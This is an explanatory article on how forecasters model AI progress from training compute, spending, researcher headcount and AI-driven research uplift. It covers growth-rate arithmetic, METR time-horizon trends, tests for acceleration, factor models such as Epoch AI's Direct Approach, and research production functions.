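# Modelling AI progress from several inputs: compute, investment, researchers and AI-driven acceleration

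## The inputs, the output and the arithmetic of growth

A model of AI progress is one or more formulas that relate how capable AI systems become to the resources that go into making them. The main resources are computing power, money, researchers and, increasingly, the work that AI systems do on AI research. All of these have been growing at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes, and forecasters disagree about how to combine them. Some extend a single trend line. Others multiply separate factors, use the production functions that economists apply to factories and laboratories, or treat AI's help with research as a feedback loop in which progress speeds up further progress. Depending on the formula, the same inputs can produce steady or explosive growth.

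### The inputs

Training compute (C_T) is the total number of calculations used to train one model. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, Our World in Data gives about 9.4 × 10²⁶. That is the highest estimate in a database of 1,102 notable models from the research nonprofit Epoch AI. About half of those models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate, so any growth rate for training compute is based on incomplete data. The rate also depends on which models one counts. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) covers only frontier language models, and attributes the growth in their training compute to more chips running in parallel, longer training runs and better processors.

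Experiment compute (C_E) is the computation that researchers use to test ideas. Some writers call it R&D compute, though company accounts tend to include final training runs under that label too. Inference compute (C_I) runs models after training, for customers or the developer's own staff. Training, experiments and inference compete for the same chips. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of its R&D compute went to experiments and other research, not to final training runs. Anthropic devotes a larger share of its compute to R&D. Less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

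Analysts often measure a company's whole fleet of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Fleet size measures how much the chips can calculate per second, while training compute is the total calculation used in training. A developer can therefore raise training compute faster than its fleet for a while, by training for longer or by giving one run a larger share of the chips.

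Spending is easier to observe, at least for companies that publish accounts, but it comes in several kinds. Epoch AI sorts AI companies' expenses into R&D compute, other compute, staff and the rest, but cannot separate out staff costs for Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so their compute spending is mostly rent. The cloud companies that own the chips report capital expenditure instead, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes as growing by a fairly steady 70% a year. Anthropic's compute spending has grown much faster, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

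Headcount (L) is the number of human researchers and engineers. The figures are rough and depend on who counts as a researcher. Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent* reports estimates from the firm Zeki Data, which cover only research and engineering staff. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* describes a plan to grow from about 4,500 to 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, but those figures include sales staff. Headcount also doesn't measure how good the people are.

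Help from AI is the hardest input to count. One approach is to measure AI's share of the work. Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). In one week of July 2026, AI-driven R&D used about 12% of the company's AI R&D compute, according to *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026). These shares do not translate directly into speed. If AI took over exactly 26% of the work without adding any time, and staff moved to the remaining 74%, output would rise by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also assists with work that people lead, or smaller, because some tasks may hold up all the others.

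The models that follow mostly require a different quantity, uplift (U), also called serial labour acceleration. An uplift of U means that AI help has the same effect as making every researcher work U times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Ten times as many researchers working at normal speed would achieve less, because people duplicate work and wait for one another.

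Estimates of uplift come largely from asking staff. Early in 2026, Anthropic's researchers gave a median estimate of 2× with the model Claude Opus 4.6, and then an average estimate of 4× with Claude Mythos Preview. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts that the gains were this large, partly because the evaluation group METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that the true gain at that time was closer to 1.6×. By November, Cotra was citing informal reports of about 12× from Anthropic staff. Outsiders have little evidence to check such reports against. Anthropic gave METR deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

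Use of AI is easier to track than its effect, and it is rising steeply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that coding-agent usage by OpenAI's researchers, valued at list prices, doubled about every month in the autumn of 2026. Twelve such doublings would multiply usage by 4,096, so the pace cannot last long. The supply of AI labour is also growing faster than the supply of chips, because each chip can run more agent work over time. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that figure with 2.6× for raw computing capacity.

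The table gives the main rates in three forms. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 0.70 | 5 months | Epoch AI |
| Training compute, all notable models, since 2010 | 4.3× | 0.63 | 6 months | Our World in Data |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2023–2025 | 4× | 0.60 | 6 months | Epoch AI |
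| World stock of AI compute, 2025 | 3× | 0.48 | 8 months | Epoch AI |
| Capacity for running AI agents, latest year | 4.6× | 0.66 | 5 months | Li |
| Cost of frontier training runs | 3.5× | 0.54 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× | 0.60 | 6 months | You |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 0.17 | 21 months | Epoch AI |
| Research and engineering staff since 2022, Anthropic | 2.52× | 0.40 | 9 months | Business Report |
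| The same, OpenAI | 1.97× | 0.29 | 12 months | Business Report |
| The same, Google DeepMind | 1.27× | 0.10 | 35 months | Business Report |

### The output

Developers also learn to get more from each calculation. Software efficiency (S) is how much capability a unit of training compute buys, relative to a base year in which S equals 1. It rises when researchers find better model designs, training methods or data. People in the field call the gains algorithmic progress or compute multipliers. Effective compute (E) combines the two:

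E = C_T × S

A developer who trains a model with 10 units of compute when S is 3 gets roughly the model that 30 units would have produced in the base year. Researchers can't observe S directly, so they infer it, usually by comparing how much compute older and newer methods need to reach the same score.

Effective compute is a measure of means, and a reader may reasonably ask what it has to do with ability. The usual link is an index of test results. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, merges 37 benchmarks into one scale. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024 (models that work through a problem at length before answering), its frontier has risen along a straight line, by 14 points a year. Training compute has meanwhile kept multiplying. When one quantity gains a fixed number of points in the time another takes to grow by a fixed factor, the first is linear in the logarithm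 of the second:

ECI ≈ a + b × log₁₀ E

Here b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds. Scaling laws give some reason to expect this shape. They are regularities that researchers have measured in controlled training runs, and they relate compute to a model's prediction error. Over the range of those experiments, multiplying compute by a given factor cuts the reducible part of the error by about the same proportion each time.

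The relation is still looser than the formula suggests. Any two series that rise smoothly over time will fit each other well, however they are connected, and the size of an index point is arbitrary. The index also rose by only 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, while Epoch AI fits a single trend to training compute for the whole period since 2020. Either software efficiency began to grow faster around 2024, or a tenfold increase in effective compute now adds more points than it did before, and the index is not enough to determine which.

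### How growth rates combine

Suppose training compute grows threefold a year and software efficiency twofold.

| Year | C_T | S | E | log₁₀ E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 36 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 216 | 2.33 |

Effective compute grows sixfold a year because compute contributes a factor of 3 and software a factor of 2. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so 0.48 orders of magnitude a year from compute plus 0.30 from software makes 0.78. In general, g_E = g_C + g_S, where g is the rate at which a quantity's logarithm grows and the subscripts stand for effective compute, compute and software. This is what people mean by "levels multiply and growth rates add". Percentage increases do not add this way. Threefold growth is a rise of 200% and twofold growth a rise of 100%, but sixfold growth is a rise of 500%.

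The rule gives a quick check on the published rates. Training costs grow 3.5× a year and each dollar buys 1.49× as much chip performance, which multiplies out to 5.2×, close to the 5× that Epoch AI reports for training compute. (The periods differ, so some of the closeness is luck.)

When one quantity is divided by another, their growth rates subtract. A company's share of the world's compute is its own compute divided by the world total, so if the company's compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, its share grows by a third each year. Epoch AI uses this to show that OpenAI and Anthropic, starting from a combined 20%, would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the supply of chips.

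Raising a quantity to a power multiplies its growth rate by that power. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, use this to explain why papers and patents on AI doubled only every ten years while computing resources doubled every two. They write output as computing capital to the power 0.2 times headcount to the power 0.8. A quantity that doubles every two years, raised to the power 0.2, doubles every ten. Headcount growth adds to this, so the match is approximate. They took the 0.2 from the share of value added in research organisations that does not go to wages, rather than fitting it to the output data. The match also depends on the measure of output, since their benchmark index doubled much faster, about every two and a half to three years.

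Multiplying a growth rate has a very different effect from multiplying a level. In the example, if a single discovery doubles software efficiency at the start, E after three years is 432 instead of 216, and it still grows sixfold a year. If AI instead helps double the *speed* of software progress, S grows fourfold a year. E then reaches 27 × 64 = 1,728 after three years, eight times the original figure, and the gap keeps widening. Overall growth rises by only about 39%, from 0.78 to 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, because training compute grows as before. To double overall growth, software would have to progress at about 3.6 times its original speed. Uplift acts on the speed of research, so a formula that treats it as another multiplier on the level of capability gives a very different forecast.

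### Linear, exponential and faster

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, exponential growth is a straight line and linear growth flattens out. Some apparent disagreements about whether progress is linear or exponential come from the choice of scale. For example, a gain of 14 points a year is linear progress in the ECI but, if the index follows log E, exponential progress in effective compute.

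Superexponential growth is growth whose rate itself rises, so the curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale. For example, a quantity that doubles in the first year, triples in the second and quadruples in the third goes from 1 to 2, 6 and 24. If that pattern continues, the quantity still stays finite at every date. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the doubling times add up to 24 months, and the formula reaches infinity at that point. On a logarithmic scale, the curve climbs towards a vertical line at that date. The simplest equation with this behaviour is dx/dt = k·x^(1+c), with k and c above zero. No real quantity becomes infinite, so something outside the formula must slow the growth by that date at the latest.

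An upward bend can be hard to see, and it does not prove feedback. Todd found that the revenue of frontier AI companies looked like a fairly straight line on a log chart, yet the yearly growth factors were 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and 8, annualised, in early 2026. They rose largely because Anthropic, which was growing 10× a year, made up an increasing share of the total, while OpenAI was growing 3–4×. Suppose two firms start with revenues of 10 and 1 and grow threefold and tenfold a year. Their total goes from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270, so its yearly growth factor rises from 3.6 to 4.8 and then 6.7, even though neither firm's growth has sped up.

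### What drives what

The causal chain starts with money, which buys or rents chips and pays staff. The chips are used to train models and test ideas, and the staff come up with the ideas and write the code for the tests. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes staff and compute as limiting each other, because researchers need compute to find out which ideas work, and without researchers there is nothing worth running. The ideas that pass these tests raise software efficiency, which combines with training compute to produce a better model.

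A better model adds to the inputs in two ways. First, customers pay for the model, and the developer spends the revenue on more compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls this the compute feedback loop. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, but new chips and data centres take time to build. Second, the developer uses the model in its own research. This is faster because the model can raise uplift without waiting for sales or construction.

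An equation for AI progress doesn't have to include every one of these factors. Spending acts almost entirely through chips and salaries, so adding investment to a formula that already includes compute and headcount may count the same money twice. Uplift depends on how good the AI models are, so it is partly a result of the progress it is supposed to explain. Does each factor need a separate function, or would a few of them, or even a single trend, predict progress just as well?

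## The view that one trend over time is enough

The simplest approach is to plot a measure of capability against the date, fit a line to the points and extend it, without modelling the inputs. There are good arguments for this even when many resources are growing at once.

### Why leaving the inputs out can work

When training compute and software efficiency each grow at a constant rate, those rates add, so the logarithm of effective compute rises in a straight line. The same is true with more inputs. If capability depends on the product of compute, staff and several other resources, each raised to some power, every resource that grows steadily adds a constant to the slope. The slope then includes the effect of every input, even those nobody has measured, so a forecaster doesn't need to identify them as long as they keep growing as before.

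Splitting the slope into its parts is also harder than it looks. Let c be the logarithm of compute and l the logarithm of headcount, and suppose that a capability index y follows

y = k + p·c + q·l

Here p and q are the points that a tenfold increase in each input adds. If both inputs grow steadily, at rates g_C and g_L, then c = c₀ + g_C·t and l = l₀ + g_L·t. Substituting these gives

y = (k + p·c₀ + q·l₀) + (p·g_C + q·g_L)·t

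A plot of y against time has one starting level and one slope. The slope equals p·g_C + q·g_L, but infinitely many pairs of p and q give the same sum. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and more data of the same kind does not solve it. Suppose compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, staff by 0.3, and the index by 12 points. The three rows below fit that history equally well.

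| p (compute) | q (staff) | Points per year so far | If staff stop growing | If compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 40 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Real inputs do not grow perfectly steadily, so p and q can be estimated, but the estimates are very uncertain. If the two inputs have a correlation of 0.99, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50, times what it would be with uncorrelated inputs, and the standard error is about seven times as large. There are also few data points to make up for this. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update of the best-known trend in AI capability, had new estimates for only 14 models, of which 11 were state of the art. A formula with separate weights for compute, money, staff and AI help could fit 11 points almost perfectly and still forecast badly.

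### METR's time horizons

METR measures how long a task AI can do, in human time. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the probability of success, P, to the human time, t:

log(P / (1 − P)) = u − v·log₂ t

The 50% time horizon is 2^(u/v), the task length at which P is one half. Task length is the time a human takes, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the estimate does not use release dates, so the exponential growth in the resulting chart is an empirical finding and not a product of the method.

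In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months and public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The newer doubling time means growth of about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the older rate.

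A forecast based on a single trend depends on the year the trend starts. In January 2026, METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, about 167 hours, requires 7.4 doublings, which would take 4, 2.7 or 1.8 years at those rates. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

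Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The check did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. That would make the human times too short by an amount that grows with difficulty, which would change the slope.

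The same multiple of human time can also add more difficulty at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI and found little difference between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, so about three of the four doublings between it and the one-hour models of early 2025 fell within this easier range. Growth since then has all been above that range, which suggests that recent progress is, if anything, more impressive than the doubling times imply. The evidence on long tasks is thin, though, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

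A trend on test tasks may also differ from the trend in real work. METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons that others had projected from ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed constant, a factor of 33 would amount to a delay of about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than projected between June and October 2026. This is a more serious objection because it concerns the slope of the trend, although the finding covers only a few months and compares OpenAI's data with projected horizons, not measured ones.

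### Testing for a bend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether one straight line was enough. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

| Curve | Formula or rule |
|---|---|
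| Single line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and one for the rest |
| Piecewise line | One line, with a change of slope if the data favour it |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) |

For time horizons, y is a logarithm, so a straight line means the horizon grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means it grows even faster. To guard against overfitting, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data only, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the exercise.

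Progress sped up on three of the four measures, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best fit across those three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single line fit WeirdML best, perhaps because that test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, or because it has only a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated are mostly about programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have trained their models hardest.

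This result partly supports the one-trend view. A single straight line from 2023 onwards fails on three measures, but the better fit is another straight line, starting in 2024. Several upward-bending curves fit almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reached a similar conclusion with a different statistical method. Its main analysis used METR's newer estimates, most of them for models released after the change of pace. A straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-shaped curve with a ceiling all fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. The average date for a one-month horizon was September 2028 with the straight line and November 2027 with the quadratic, while the S-shaped curve almost never reached that horizon. The analysis also included a curve that reaches infinity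 at a finite date. The data barely changed the initial assumption about that date, so they contain almost no information about it.

The later figures are closer to the faster forecast. Going from 27 hours to a working month takes 2.6 doublings, and at 3.6 months per doubling, that would happen in about September 2027. The two sets of figures are based on different tasks, so this is weak evidence for an upward bend, but it does count against the S-shaped curve with a low ceiling.

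Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*. Claiming that progress has bent requires a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature. No measure of AI capability has this property, so a forecaster can remove or create a bend by stretching or squeezing the vertical axis. The objection has less force when the question is about the measure itself, such as when AI will complete month-long software tasks, because that date doesn't depend on how anyone draws the axis.

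### Extending trends to automated research

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, used several simple extrapolations to estimate when AI could take over AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI systems doing research than the best human team in the world without AI.

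One extrapolation extends the recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments and learning from them, in a straight line. It gives a date of July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters. The result relies on evidence that AI progress has recently been faster than its historical rate. Because the extrapolation is a simplified version of the group's larger AI Futures Model, it is not an independent check on that model.

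Extending labour uplift exponentially gives a later date, mid-2028. The data are staff reports of their own productivity. If staff exaggerate, the true date is later, but Lifland and colleagues also see reasons to think an exponential is too cautious. A third method, which uses a graph from Anthropic of how its R&D tasks have moved between levels of automation, gives late 2027.

They also extrapolated the relation between uplift and the ECI. Each extra point on the index seems to raise uplift by a larger factor than before, and they extended that increase linearly. This gives a forecast of December 2027 if the self-reports are accurate, or July 2027 if AI was giving no meaningful help a year earlier.

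These dates all fall within about a year of one another. Several of the methods depend on information from one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. None of the methods allows for automation speeding up research further before the target date, so the dates are too late if that effect is strong. They could also be too early if compute or another input grows more slowly than it has so far.

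### When an input changes pace

The example with compute and staff shows the main limit of the one-trend view. In all three rows of the table, progress is 12 points a year while both inputs grow as before, and an extrapolated line works well for as long as that lasts. If staff numbers stop growing, the right forecast could be 12 points a year, 6 or none, and a line fitted against time can't show which. The same is true if growth in compute slows. The extrapolation continues at the old rate until there are enough new data to correct it.

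A single trend also doesn't show why the pace of progress changed, and the cause affects what happens next. Several things changed around the time progress sped up in 2024. Developers used more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They also spent more inference compute on each answer, and models began to reason at length. *METR Time Horizons* argues that reinforcement learning could grow very fast because it started as a small share of training compute. Once it makes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as compute itself, so the paper expects a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. Two years at the faster pace would still leave horizons about ten times longer than on the old trend. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 shows no sign of the slowdown so far.

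Todd faced the same difficulty with a single model. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd considered four explanations: chance, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that carry over to longer and longer tasks, and AI making Anthropic's researchers much faster. If it was chance, the next models should fall back to the trend. A one-off increase in compute would bring later progress forward without raising the long-run rate, whereas general skills or faster researchers could lead to further acceleration. Todd found chance and compute most plausible but could not rule out the other two. METR later needed Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much of a speed-up came from AI.

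Estimating the effect of each input separately requires cases in which the inputs grew at different rates. For example, research staff have grown much faster at Anthropic than at Google DeepMind. But the two companies also differ in compute, data and management, and they learn from each other's results, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of staff. Researchers can estimate the contribution of software without this problem by running controlled experiments that train models with old and new methods on the same amount of compute.

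## The view that progress is a product of independent factors

To forecast what happens when one input slows down, forecasters usually split effective compute into three parts:

E = I × D × S

Here, I is the money a developer spends on a training run, D is the amount of computation each dollar buys, and S is software efficiency. Training compute is C_T = I × D. The forecaster draws a separate curve for each factor and multiplies the three.

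The dispute is over whether anyone can forecast each factor without looking at the other two. The multiplication is hard to dispute, because dollars times calculations per dollar equals calculations, and S is defined as the number that converts actual compute into its base-year equivalent.

Spending on frontier training runs currently grows 3.5× a year, and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49×. If software efficiency grows 3× a year, the lowest figure cited in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, mostly at Google DeepMind), effective compute grows 15.6× a year. In orders of magnitude, spending adds 0.54 a year, hardware 0.17 and software 0.48, for a total of 1.19. *From AGI to ASI* uses longer-run averages of 2.5× for spending and 1.5× for hardware. With the same software figure, these give 11.25× a year, which the paper rounds down to 10×. Ten years at 10× a year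 would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

They also warn that the uncertainty in each factor compounds. Most of it comes from software progress, for which Epoch AI's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. With training compute growing 5× a year, gaining five orders of magnitude of effective compute would take five years at the bottom of that range and about two at the top.

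### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized this style of forecasting in June 2024 with *From GPT-4 to AGI*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute was growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year and algorithmic efficiency by another 0.5. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, effective compute had grown by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, and models had gone from roughly a preschooler's abilities to those of a smart high-school student. Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow by another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5, and therefore expected a similar jump in ability.

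The compute part of this forecast has held up. Aschenbrenner gave GPT-4's training compute as 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵, and Our World in Data's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 24 to 118 times as much. The two releases were three and a half years apart, so training compute grew by 0.4 to 0.6 orders of magnitude a year.

Aschenbrenner left "unhobbling" out of the total and treated it as an extra. He used the term for changes that let people use abilities a model already has, such as allowing it to reason step by step or giving it tools. Some of these gains can be expressed as an equivalent increase in compute. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, could be worth more than a tenfold increase in compute on mathematics problems. But the equivalents differ greatly from task to task. An accurate forecast of effective compute can therefore still lead to a wrong forecast of what AI can do.

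The essay also used the separate factors to argue about when advanced AI might arrive. Spending could rise quickly until a computing cluster cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, and then only about as fast as the economy. Chips had gained a lot from specialising in AI, which can happen only once. Since these factors would all slow in the early 2030s, Aschenbrenner argued that people should express their uncertainty over how many orders of magnitude of effective compute advanced AI requires, rather than directly over the year it arrives. Someone who spreads their probability evenly over the next 15 orders of magnitude will then put most of it on the few years in which effective compute grows fastest.

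### The Direct Approach model

Epoch AI built a more formal version in 2023 to forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The model multiplies the three factors for each year and compares the result with a threshold, T. Transformative AI becomes possible in the first year in which

I × D × S > T

The threshold comes from a method called the Direct Approach, which is based on how much of a model's writing a human judge must read to reliably tell it from an expert's. The judge needs more text as the model's prediction error falls. Epoch AI assumed that AI would be transformative once the judge needed about as much text as a scientific paper contains, and used a scaling law to estimate the compute for a model that good. The scaling law describes an ideal judge, so the calculation also includes a guess at how many times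 more text a person would need, with a median of 53.

Epoch AI treated the estimated compute requirement as a soft upper bound, because there may be ways to automate reasoning that need less compute than imitating human text. It therefore moved the whole distribution towards 10²⁵ calculations, about the size of the largest training run at the time. For example, a requirement of 10³² calculations became 10³⁰.

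Each factor has its own growth rate and its own limit.

| Factor | Starting point and growth | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $61 million in 2023, growing 2.5× to 3.5× a year | Between 0.0137% and 1.46% of gross world product |
| Computation per dollar | Trend in the speed of top chips, plus gains from specialised designs | At most 250× from specialisation |
| Software efficiency | 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the rate in computer vision, adjusted for other kinds of AI | A maximum gain over the 2023 level |

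With gross world product at its 2023 level, the limits on spending are about $16 billion and $1.7 trillion. If spending tripled each year, it would reach these limits in about 2028 and 2032.

For spending and software, the model applies the limit gradually. If v is the value without a limit and l is the limit, the model uses

l × (1 − e^(−v/l))

With a spending limit of $100 billion, an unlimited projection of $10 billion becomes $9.5 billion, $100 billion becomes $63 billion, and $1 trillion becomes almost exactly $100 billion. Spending growth is nearly unaffected at first, then slows toward zero as spending approaches the limit.

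Epoch AI ran the model many times, drawing each growth rate, limit and threshold from a probability distribution. Transformative AI was possible by 2030 in 57% of the runs and by 2050 in 85%, with a median date of 2029. Epoch AI presented these figures to illustrate what careful extrapolation gives, not as its overall view. They depend heavily on the threshold, which was based partly on a poll of Epoch AI's staff.

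### Why separate the factors?

Different factors require different evidence, so people with different expertise can work on them. Epoch AI, for example, estimates chip performance per dollar from the sales and prices of 24 kinds of chip. Performance per dollar hardly changed from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Someone who knows the chip industry can estimate when the next large improvement will come without knowing anything about AI research.

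A product can also be checked against a direct measurement. Epoch AI split training compute another way, into the number of chips, the length of training and the speed of each chip. For models with data on all three, the product grew 4.27× a year, while recorded training compute grew 4.17×. Although training compute is exactly the product of the three factors, multiplying their separately estimated growth rates gives only about 3.6×, because each estimate is missing data for different models.

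When one factor nears a limit, overall growth can slow in a way that a single trend line would not predict. The length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects it to reach nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that are probably not worthwhile, because a developer who waited could start with better chips and methods. If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year.

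### Counting the same money twice

It is tempting to extend the product by giving every growing input its own multiplier:

progress = compute × investment × headcount × AI acceleration

Compute and investment overlap, however. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a training run at 10¹⁸ calculations per dollar, for a total of 10²⁶ calculations. A year later the developer spends $350 million and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, so the new run uses 5.2 × 10²⁶. Training compute has grown 5.2×, and that figure already includes the extra $250 million. Multiplying it by the 3.5× growth in investment counts the extra money twice and gives 18×. After three years at these rates, the true increase is about 140-fold and the double-counted one about 6,000-fold.

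Compute and investment overlap heavily in practice. Epoch AI attributes most of the 4.4× yearly growth in training compute since 2010 to increased spending. Investment also overlaps with headcount. Epoch AI estimated that research staff made up 29–49% of the full cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and hardware made up most of the rest.

A statistician could try to avoid the problem by estimating an exponent for each input instead of setting them all to one. Since C_T = I × D, a formula with compute to the power a and investment to the power b becomes

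C_T^a × I^b = I^(a+b) × D^a

The total effect of a dollar is then a + b, and a forecaster can estimate a and b separately only if the price of computation varies independently of spending. The exponent b would then measure what money achieves other than by buying training compute. Money does have such an effect, since OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on training data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A forecaster who thinks this matters should add spending on data as a separate input instead of multiplying by total investment.

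### Acting on a level and acting on a rate

Headcount and AI assistance cause a different problem, because they change how fast S rises, while the level of S depends on all the research so far. If a company doubles its research staff overnight, the model it finished training yesterday is no better, and its next model will improve only as the new people make discoveries. If all the researchers left, a formula that multiplies capability by headcount would put capability at zero, although the existing models would work as well as before and the company could train more of them with the same methods.

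The product therefore already includes the work of researchers. If S tripled last year, that increase includes whatever researchers and their AI tools achieved, so multiplying by growth in headcount or in uplift would count the same work twice.

Economists have a standard equation for this, which Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies to AI. Human researchers and AI systems both contribute to research output, and research output determines how fast the technology changes. Written for software efficiency, with R for research effort, the equation is

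dS/dt = k × R^λ × S^(1−β)

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. The difficulty exponent, β, describes how strongly past gains slow down further ones. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

g_S = k × R^λ / S^β

If β is zero, the growth rate depends only on research effort. If β is above zero, the same effort produces slower growth as S rises.

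To compare this with a headcount multiplier, suppose λ is 1 and S is growing 3× a year when a company doubles its research effort and then keeps it constant. The table shows the ratio of S to what it would have been without the doubling.

| How research effort enters | At once | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the level of S | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Acts on the rate, β = 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
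| Acts on the rate, β = 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The gap widens without limit if β is zero and approaches a factor of two if β is 1, so in the second case the simple multiplier gives roughly the right answer after a delay. For any β above zero, doubling research effort eventually multiplies S by 2^(λ/β).

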